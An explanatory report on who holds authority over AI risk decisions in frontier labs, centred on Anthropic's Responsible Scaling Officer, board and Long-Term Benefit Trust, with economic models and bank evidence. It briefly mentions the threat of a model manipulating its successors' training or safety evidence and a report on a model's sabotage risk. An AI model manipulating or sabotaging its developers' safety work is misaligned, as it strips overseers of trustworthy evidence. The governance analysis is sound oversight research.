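# Named risk-governance posts and committees in AI labs, and the authority they hold

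## Formal and real authority over risk decisions

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the largest. Since 2023 these companies have published policies on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, and have created posts and committees to carry the policies out. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Head of Preparedness, and Google DeepMind has safety councils. The people in these posts help decide whether a model is safe enough to build, use or sell. How much they actually decide depends partly on the authority the policies give them, and also on who understands the test results and what happens if nobody objects.

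A company faces risk decisions at several points in a model's life. It has to decide whether to train the model at all, and whether to continue if early tests look worrying. Staff can then use the model inside the company to write code or run experiments, well before any outsider sees it. Allowing this is also a risk decision, because a model with wide access to a developer's systems could do damage there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the danger that a model might manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The release decision is rarely a simple yes or no, because a company can limit access to selected customers or add filters that block certain requests. Last, a company may have to decide whether to withdraw a model that people already use. It cannot do this if it has published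 the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), since anyone may hold a copy.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. It usually sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that apply at each. For example, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters, access controls and security measures for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks in their AI rules. However, Anthropic still calls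 its framework voluntary, and a company that writes its own policy also chooses who will apply it.

### Decision rights

A decision right is a written entitlement to take part in a decision. The weakest is the right to be informed, which means the holder learns what others have decided, perhaps too late to do anything about it. A right to advise guarantees that the holder is heard before the decision, though whoever decides can disregard the advice. A right to propose lets the holder put forward an option, which is more valuable than it sounds when nobody else knows enough to draft one.

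Approval and veto powers both let the holder stop an action such as a model release. A release that needs approval cannot go ahead until the holder grants it, while a release subject to a veto goes ahead unless the holder intervenes. An override is the right to set aside another body's recommendation or veto. Amendment power is the right to change the framework that holders of the other powers apply.

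The main posts and committees hold these rights on paper:

| Company | Post or committee | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly | Approve; propose amendments |
| Anthropic | Board of directors | Amend; be informed; approve in one special case |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Be informed; advise on amendments; approve in the same special case |
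| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | Advise, through the team that tests models |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advise |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Approve; override the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Veto: can delay or halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Safety councils | Approve the response when a model nears a danger threshold (2025 framework) |
| Meta | Leadership team | Approve, or ask for more tests or safeguards (2025 framework) |

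The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal group that reviews the evidence on a model's dangers. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report assessing the risks of its models. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, decide what follows from it for development and release, and then tell the board and the trust. Under the policy of July 2026, however, Anthropic needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust if its reason for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, so one more adds little. Either body can then block the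 decision.

### How control moves to whoever has the information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In companies, people often have formal authority without full real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Aghion and Tirole's explanation, which is standard in economics, is based on information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly the same things.

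In the model, a "principal" holds the formal right to choose one of several projects, or none, and a subordinate, the "agent", investigates the projects and recommends one. The projects initially look identical to both, and each can put effort into finding out what they would yield. The principal learns everything about every project with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e; otherwise, they learn nothing. Doing nothing yields zero to both, and some projects are bad enough that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

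With probability E, the holder of formal authority knows the facts and chooses the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate says. With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate knows the facts, and she follows his recommendation. With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither of them knows the facts and the default applies, which in the model means no project.

The holder accepts the recommendation in the middle case because she expects to gain more from it than from doing nothing. Let B be her gain from the project she would choose with full information, and αB her expected gain from the project the subordinate would choose. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence parameter. His preferred project is worth as much to her as her own when α is 1, and almost nothing when α is near zero. Doing nothing gains her zero, so an uninformed holder accepts whenever α is greater than zero. Leaving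 aside the cost of effort, her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

That is a very weak condition, and it assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the holder of formal authority. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. If some projects he might favour would harm her, her formal right still helps her even when she is uninformed, because she can withhold approval until he produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful ones. A board of directors with no expertise in AI can do much the same by refusing to sign anything without a written safety case.

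Suppose a chief executive holds the right to approve releases and a specialist safety team makes recommendations. The chief executive is busy running the company and fully understands one release in five, so E = 0.2. The team fully understands nine in ten, so e = 0.9. These values are illustrative but plausible.

| What settles the matter | Calculation | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's own judgement | E | 0.20 |
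| The safety team's recommendation | (1 − E)e = 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| The default | (1 − E)(1 − e) = 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |

The chief executive has all of the formal authority here, and the team has most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that who holds the formal right matters only when both parties know the facts. Giving the team the formal right as well would therefore make a difference in at most E × e = 0.18 of cases, provided that neither party changes how hard they work as a result.

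In the model, they do adjust. The subordinate puts in less effort the more often he expects to be overruled. The holder looks into more cases when her stake is high, and fewer when the subordinate is diligent and shares her aims. If the chief executive investigated six releases in ten, a discouraged team might understand only five in ten. The shares would then be 0.60 for the chief executive, 0.20 for the team and 0.20 for releases that nobody understood. The chief executive would have far more control, but the share of releases that nobody understood would have more than doubled.

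Aghion and Tirole also show how real authority can pass to subordinates while a superior keeps formal authority. This happens when the superior oversees too many matters or when a decision is too urgent for her to investigate. They remark that directors who get involved only once the papers arrive usually have to approve them. Overload and urgency are both familiar in a company that releases new models every few months.

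A subordinate may also withhold information from the holder of formal authority. Let β be the counterpart of α for the subordinate, the fraction of his best payoff that he can expect when the holder gets her way. If he passes on material that makes her own inquiries easier, she will more often form an independent view and act on it, and he gains from this only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.9, a safety team would gain from helping the chief executive decide independently only if it expected the chief executive's choices to give it more than 90% of its best payoff. A subordinate who holds the formal right always gains from a better-informed superior. In Aghion and Tirole's model the subordinate is purely self-interested, but real safety staff may share evidence out of professional duty or because the framework obliges them to. A written duty to report is valuable partly because staff can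 have an incentive to withhold evidence.

### When the default is to release

The theoretical model assumes that nothing happens if nobody knows anything. For an AI company, that would mean the AI model stays unreleased. But a company with a launch date and rivals close behind may treat release as the default, and then the same probabilities give quite different results.

The company now releases the model in the 8 per cent of cases where neither side knows the facts. The larger change is in how the chief executive responds to the team. Among models that an informed safety team would want to hold back, let D be what an uninformed chief executive expects to gain from releasing one. The chief executive now accepts the team's recommendation only if αB > D, whereas before α > 0 was enough. If D is 0.6B, α has to exceed 0.6. With α at 0.5, the chief executive sets the recommendation aside and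 the team's 72 per cent of cases also go to the default. The company then releases by default in 80 per cent of these cases, even though nobody's formal rights have changed and the team knows as much as it did before.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which amounts to a written default to stop. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in certain competitive conditions, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less alarmed than some other critics,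 partly because the older policy had an escape clause if competitors did not match its safeguards, and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, which would mean the default was already weaker in practice than on paper.

The effect of a right also depends on whether it applies before or after a decision. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop projects only after they have started. She steps in only when letting a project continue would do more harm than stopping it, so she lets smaller mistakes stand. A company considering whether to withdraw a model is in this position, as is a committee that hears of a release only when the launch is under way. Intervening becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on the product.

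### Evidence from bank risk officers

Frontier AI companies are too few, and their safety posts too new, for much statistical work, but banks have had chief risk officers since at least the 1990s, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 tested them. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared 2006 governance data on 372 US banks with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They could establish reporting lines for only 85 of the larger banks. After controlling for size, capital and other characteristics, their baseline estimate was that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest, while banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive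 board made no significant difference to returns. The result is suggestive but fragile, since only seven risk officers in the sample reported to the board and six to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out hidden common causes. For example, a cautious bank might both have its risk officer report to the board and hold safer assets. The study also measured outcomes for shareholders and profits, whereas the people at risk from an AI company are mostly outsiders.

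*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, uses a larger body of data but addresses a slightly different question. It covers 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank on an index of six facts, including whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had smaller losses on their worst trading days in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and better returns. In data for 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next, even when each bank was compared only with itself. Ellul and Yerramilli also wanted to test the rival hypothesis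 that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the traders, a possibility that is also relevant to AI companies. The results count against that hypothesis but do not establish that stronger risk controls caused the lower risk. A bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart, although their further tests suggest that changes in banks' appetite for risk do not fully explain the results. The index also measures the officer's rank and pay, but not whom the officer reports to, so the only evidence on reporting lines is still from the 13 banks in the smaller study.

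### Four questions to ask of any post

The model and the bank studies suggest four things worth knowing about anyone with a say over an AI model's risks.

1. Who appoints and removes the holder? An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss has a reason to recommend what the chief executive already wants. The formal right may then be intact while its holder uses it only when nobody minds.

2. What can the holder stop? A right over public release does not reach a model that staff are already using inside the company. It matters as well whether the holder must give consent beforehand or has to intervene afterwards, because only a requirement of consent makes inaction keep the model back.

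3. Who can overrule the holder? An advisory group may have great influence for years, as the 0.72 in the worked example suggests, and lose it the first time its advice collides with something the chief executive cares about more. A right of override also costs little to use if nobody outside the room learns of it.

4. Who can change the rules? A veto is worth only as much as the framework behind it, and someone who cannot override a decision may be able to rewrite the threshold that triggered it. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

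## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The promise carried over into version 2, as Williams and Freund note, and remains in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The RSO is an Anthropic employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Two Anthropic co-founders, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, have held the post. On paper, the RSO shares the final say over risk decisions with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the policy contains very little on how the two should share it.

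### Six duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO and adds that there may be others:

1. Propose updates to the policy when it needs them.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee the policy's implementation, which includes making sure it has enough resources.
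5. Receive and deal with reports that somebody may have broken the policy.
6. Make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The right to approve model decisions is, on paper, the strongest of these powers. It covers development, so in principle it applies even to a model that only Anthropic's own staff will ever use. Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant" and so need approval, though presumably the RSO does not have to approve every small experiment.

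Contract review matters because a contract can restrict a company's ability to withhold a model. If Anthropic promised a cloud provider early access to every new model, holding one back would mean breaking the contract as well as losing sales. The RSO should catch such a clause, but the policy mentions only a right to review contracts, not to refuse them.

The power to interpret the policy may matter more than it appears to, because version 3.4 leaves a lot to judgement. For example, the threshold for AI that automates AI research counts as crossed if, among other things, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring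 a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Somebody has to choose the baseline, estimate the current rate and work out how much of the change is due to AI. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays level.

These details became important in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus amendment in which Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination" that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models. In a system card (a safety document that accompanies a model) dated one day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card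 is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

But some of Anthropic's obligations depend on the difference. For example, the company must commission an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. The policy is unclear on whether this obligation applies when the company as a whole has met the threshold but no released model has, and it is the RSO's job to decide.

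### How a Risk Report becomes a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones did. Company specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the drafters may revise it in response. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment.

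The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Once they approve the assessment, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

It is a sensible rule to send directors the staff's criticism along with the report. The criticism shows them where to start asking questions, and the rule makes it harder for the report's writers to hide a disagreement. But the directors normally see the report and the criticism only after the chief executive and the RSO have decided, so if they disagreed, they would have to reverse that decision.

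Anthropic can also release a model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of the new one. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The RSO must still approve deployment decisions in these cases, but the policy does not require the staff feedback or the formal notice to the board and the trust that are part of the procedure for Risk Reports. The trust does receive regular briefings, and the next Risk Report must revisit decisions to use such models internally and discuss whether they still look reasonable. In practice, there is also some review before internal deployment, which the August 2026 report covers in its own section.

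Outside review mostly comes late too. When Anthropic arranges a full external review, it sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. If the RSO alone judges that redactions have removed important information, the report counts as "significantly redacted". External review is then compulsory if the report covers a highly capable model. The same judgment by the chief executive, the board or the trust has the same effect.

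METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, has published one such outside opinion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed and five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and much other internal data, so its disagreement carries some weight, but the review came far too late to influence the original approval.

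### The exception for risks that competitors pose anyway

The board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for an argument based on the danger that competitors pose regardless of what Anthropic does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies each have an equally dangerous model, and that together these models create a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. If one company withdrew its model, most malicious users would switch to the other four, and the chance might fall only to 1.9 per cent. Each company could then truthfully say that it adds just a tenth of a percentage point, but if all five carry on for this reason, the risk stays at 2 per cent. A company can use this argument to justify almost anything if its competitors are behaving badly enough, so it makes sense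 to require more than the usual two signatures.

If Anthropic believes that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high and relies even partly on the argument, it must also disclose how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

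Anthropic can therefore rely on the argument enough to have to disclose it, but not enough to need approval from the board and the trust. The policy has no test for when the argument's part becomes a major role. The RSO, who interprets the policy, and the chief executive seem to decide this, and they would lose their exclusive control if they decided that the role was major. The board and the trust would still see the report and could object to the classification, but under the ordinary procedure they could do so only after the approval.

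### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The most natural reading is that both have to approve. Anthropic sends the Risk Report to both for approval, and separately lists approving model decisions among the RSO's duties. If so, either can block a decision, and a deadlock keeps the model back. But Anthropic has not given the RSO an explicit veto, a tie-break or a procedure for taking the dispute to the board. A chief executive could argue that the two are meant to decide together and that, as in most companies, the more senior person prevails when they disagree.

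If Amodei went ahead without an approval that the policy requires, the RSO or any other employee could report the violation. Anthropic would have to notify the board promptly if it substantiated the report and found a material safety risk. This makes it difficult to ignore the RSO quietly, but it depends on someone being willing to accuse the chief executive.

Appointment and removal are a bigger gap. Anthropic describes the RSO as a "designated member of staff" but does not specify who designates the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them. The policy also does not rule out combining the post with another job or require the company to tell the board when the post changes hands. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, a new RSO may reverse a refusal to approve a model. Giving the board the sole right to appoint and remove the RSO would fix most of this. The bank study by Aebi and colleagues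 offers slight support for the idea.

### A research leader as risk officer

Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed McCandlish as RSO. McCandlish was also chief technology officer when he handed over the role. Kaplan is a physicist who worked with Amodei on scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI models improve as they grow. He also developed Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles.

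It is less clear who holds the post now. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), a profile of the founders published on 19 November, lists Kaplan's responsibilities as technical research, model evaluation and reducing the risks of advanced AI, but does not mention the RSO post. Two weeks earlier, in a social media message reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work and promised a report on where the company stood against the RSP. An RSO might announce such a report, but he did not claim the title. Kaplan may well still be the RSO. Anthropic's policy requires the company to have an RSO but not to name that person publicly.

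There is a good case for giving the job to somebody like Kaplan. He can understand the test results himself instead of relying on a summary from the people who ran the tests, so he has real authority as well as the formal right to approve. Researchers are likely to take his objections seriously, and so is Amodei, who has worked with him for years. Ellul and Yerramilli's results on senior risk officers in banks also support this.

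The argument against this arrangement is that the officer approves work he leads. If the chief science officer is responsible for research, model evaluation and approval, he helps build the model, test it and decide whether the tests are good enough. This can cause problems even if he acts in good faith. Somebody who has spent a year on a training method will probably be inclined to interpret ambiguous results in its favor, and any delay he orders will hold up his colleagues' work. Banks try to avoid this conflict by separating the people who take risks from those who control them, so the evidence from banks may not apply to a risk officer who also runs research.

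Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned stock-market listing, describes a special share for a company that the seven co-founders own together. The share will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, though it will not control the directors whom the trust elects. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish among the company's members. A co-founder who shares that control is much harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he is also a long-standing partner of the chief executive he is supposed to check, and probably has a large part of his wealth in Anthropic.

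A founder in this post could probably enforce an objection, but it is much less certain that he would raise one, and his seniority does not make that more likely. Moving model evaluation to someone outside his management line would reduce the conflict while keeping his expertise.

Outsiders also see little of the RSO's part in decisions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei himself announced, in a blog post, that Anthropic had postponed initial training of its next model from November to January. The RSO may have proposed the delay, approved it or simply agreed to it.

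### Checks on the officer

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. Under version 3.4, they must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic undertakes to investigate promptly, take corrective action if it substantiates the report, keep a record and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on the reports, including those it could not substantiate.

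Anthropic issued revised rules on noncompliance and retaliation internally in February 2026 and made them public in March, according to its page of updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The revision to these separate rules added more reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful to someone who has noticed something odd but does not want to start a formal investigation into a colleague. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

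These protections are fairly strong against an RSO who ignores the rules, but weaker against one who follows them and makes a bad decision. An RSO who reads the report, considers the feedback and then approves a dangerous model has complied with the policy, so there may be no breach to report. The RSO also interprets the policy and can influence what counts as a breach. There is a special rule for complaints about the RSO but none for complaints about the chief executive, even though the two decide together.

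Employees can still object to the substance of a decision if they know enough about it. Anthropic must share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them. Before July 2026, it had to share that version with all staff who held regular security clearance. Those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means fewer people can check the RSO's reasoning against all the evidence.

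About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Given how often Anthropic must publish Risk Reports, each review should cover two to four of them. The reviewer might find that the company skipped the internal feedback or failed to notify the board. The reviewer would not assess whether the RSO was right to approve a report, because Anthropic limits the review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes".

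Anthropic has admitted to breaking its own procedures before. In October 2024, Anthropic looked back on the first year of the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well models work autonomously, without making the change to the policy that one reading of the rules required.
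- Some of its tests left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is trivial, but the weak tests are more serious, because a test that underestimates a model can lead the company to approve a dangerous one. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, and it had disclosed the problem in its internal capabilities report. No outsider appears to have taken part in this assessment, based on Anthropic's account.

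In three of the four cases, Anthropic's response included changing the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the autonomy test, and acknowledged that nobody could yet calculate the safety margin with confidence. These may all have been improvements. Anthropic found, for example, that the three-month interval had led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. But the RSO, who is responsible for making sure the company follows the rules, also helps propose new ones, and outsiders can find it difficult to tell whether a company changed a rule because it was bad or because it was inconvenient.

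### Version 2 and the decision on Claude Opus 4

The best-known decision under the policy came in May 2025, when version 2.2 was in force. At the time, Anthropic relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards of increasing strictness. Its models until then had the ASL-2 safeguards. To go ahead with a new model, Anthropic had to either show that ASL-2 was adequate because the model was far enough from the danger thresholds, or put the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

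The procedure resembled the current one but differed in several respects:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | A Capability Report on what the model can do and, if necessary, a Safeguards Report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Main question | Is the model far from the threshold? If not, are the required safeguards in place? | Is the risk assessment adequate, and do the benefits justify the risks? |
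| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Internal feedback | Likely before the decision if the stakes are high | Before the decision |
| Notice to the board and the trust | Before the company goes ahead with deployment | Promptly after approval |

The newer procedure is better in one way, because the chief executive and the RSO now always see the staff's criticism before they decide. But the board and the trust are no longer guaranteed to hear about a deployment before it happens. Under version 2.2, an employee could point out that the company had not met a fairly definite requirement. Now the employee would have to show that somebody had weighed risks and benefits wrongly, which is harder. The chief executive and the RSO therefore have more discretion than before, even though their formal right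 to decide has hardly changed.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the model. It was concerned that Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but said in its announcement that it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for all its earlier models. Part of the evidence came from a trial, described in the model's system card, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

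Under version 2.2, Amodei and Kaplan, who was the RSO, had the final say. Since October 2024 the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds. This made it easier for them to be cautious, because they could apply the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 if nobody could show it was safe under the old ones, without having to prove it was dangerous.

Anthropic also had the new safeguards ready. It had published its plans for ASL-3 seven months earlier, including filters that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, further monitoring afterwards and tighter control over access to the model's weights. Activating these safeguards brought costs and some unwanted refusals, but it did not require Amodei and Kaplan to delay the launch. Their decision is good evidence that they would accept a stricter standard when the results were uncertain. The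 RSO's authority would have faced a much harder test if the safeguards had been six months from completion.

The company had also relaxed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Version 2.2 removed the requirement to protect the model against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal its weights. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. The argument is plausible, and the board had to approve the change. But the chief executive and the RSO, who were responsible for proposing amendments, were also about to certify that the company met the standard.

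Later decisions relied less on clear test results. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version 2 threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced version 2 with version 3.

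## The trust and the board committee above Anthropic's officer

Anthropic's board of directors and the LTBT are above the chief executive and the RSO. The board can overrule both of them on any release, since Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives directors ultimate control of the business and the power to dismiss the chief executive. The trust has no such general power. It elects most of the directors and has some rights over risk decisions under the RSP, but it can block a decision itself only in the exceptional case where a Risk Report relies heavily on the danger competitors pose anyway.

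### The trustees and their one share

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve a year at a time and elect their successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

Neil Buddy Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic also recruited Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the financial crisis. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist, had joined Shah, Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine on the trust. Anthropic had earlier announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, but it is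 not clear whether he is still a trustee.

The trust's power over the board comes from a single share of a special class, Class T. Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, that share let the trust elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. In 2023, the trust could elect only one of five directors, a number due to rise to three, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained.

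The trust's four seats on the seven-member board give it a majority only when all four are filled. Its appointees first outnumbered the other directors when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, as Anthropic announced at the time. But Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and under the company's certificate of incorporation the chief executive normally broke ties. For more than four months, Amodei could therefore have won a vote even if every director elected by the trust opposed him.

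Anthropic promised in its October prospectus that the trust's directors would make up a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats.

### Who votes on what after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share; 49.9% of the total on general matters |
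| F | Founder LLC, owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

Only Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's profits. The other three exist purely to distribute control.

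A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it casts the Class F share's votes, so any four of the seven co-founders can direct them, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders also own Class A shares, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's votes from those at 1.6 per cent of the company's total after the offering. If all seven agree, they have about 61 per cent of the votes (50.1 + 7 × 1.6), so outside investors cannot outvote them in a general vote.

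General matters include the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The seventh director reportedly also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder who chairs the board, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to select board candidates, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Class F share. If the consent rule applies to Kreps's former seat, the trust needs the committee's agreement to fill it.

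Abolishing the trust would be difficult. Before the listing, shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities in several other share classes. The certificate gave the other shareholders no way to override the trust, and loops presumed that any such mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus three weeks later and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

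The two accounts are compatible, since loops described the company before Anthropic created the employees' Class E shares for the offering. Overriding the trust may well be one of the "limited matters" on which those shares vote. The trust is therefore well protected against outside investors, but less so against the company's leaders and employees.

If enough founders leave, the Class F share will lose its power, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The board will also become staggered at that point, with only some directors up for election each year. This slows any attempt to take over the board by winning shareholder votes.

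### What the trust can do about a risk decision

The trust's rights over directors are indirect, because the directors make the decisions. Its direct rights come from the RSP:

- Anthropic briefs the trust regularly and sends it each approved Risk Report.
- The board must consult the trust before it changes the RSP.
- The trust approves the choice of external reviewers and can request an external review of a Risk Report.
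- The trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument about competitors.

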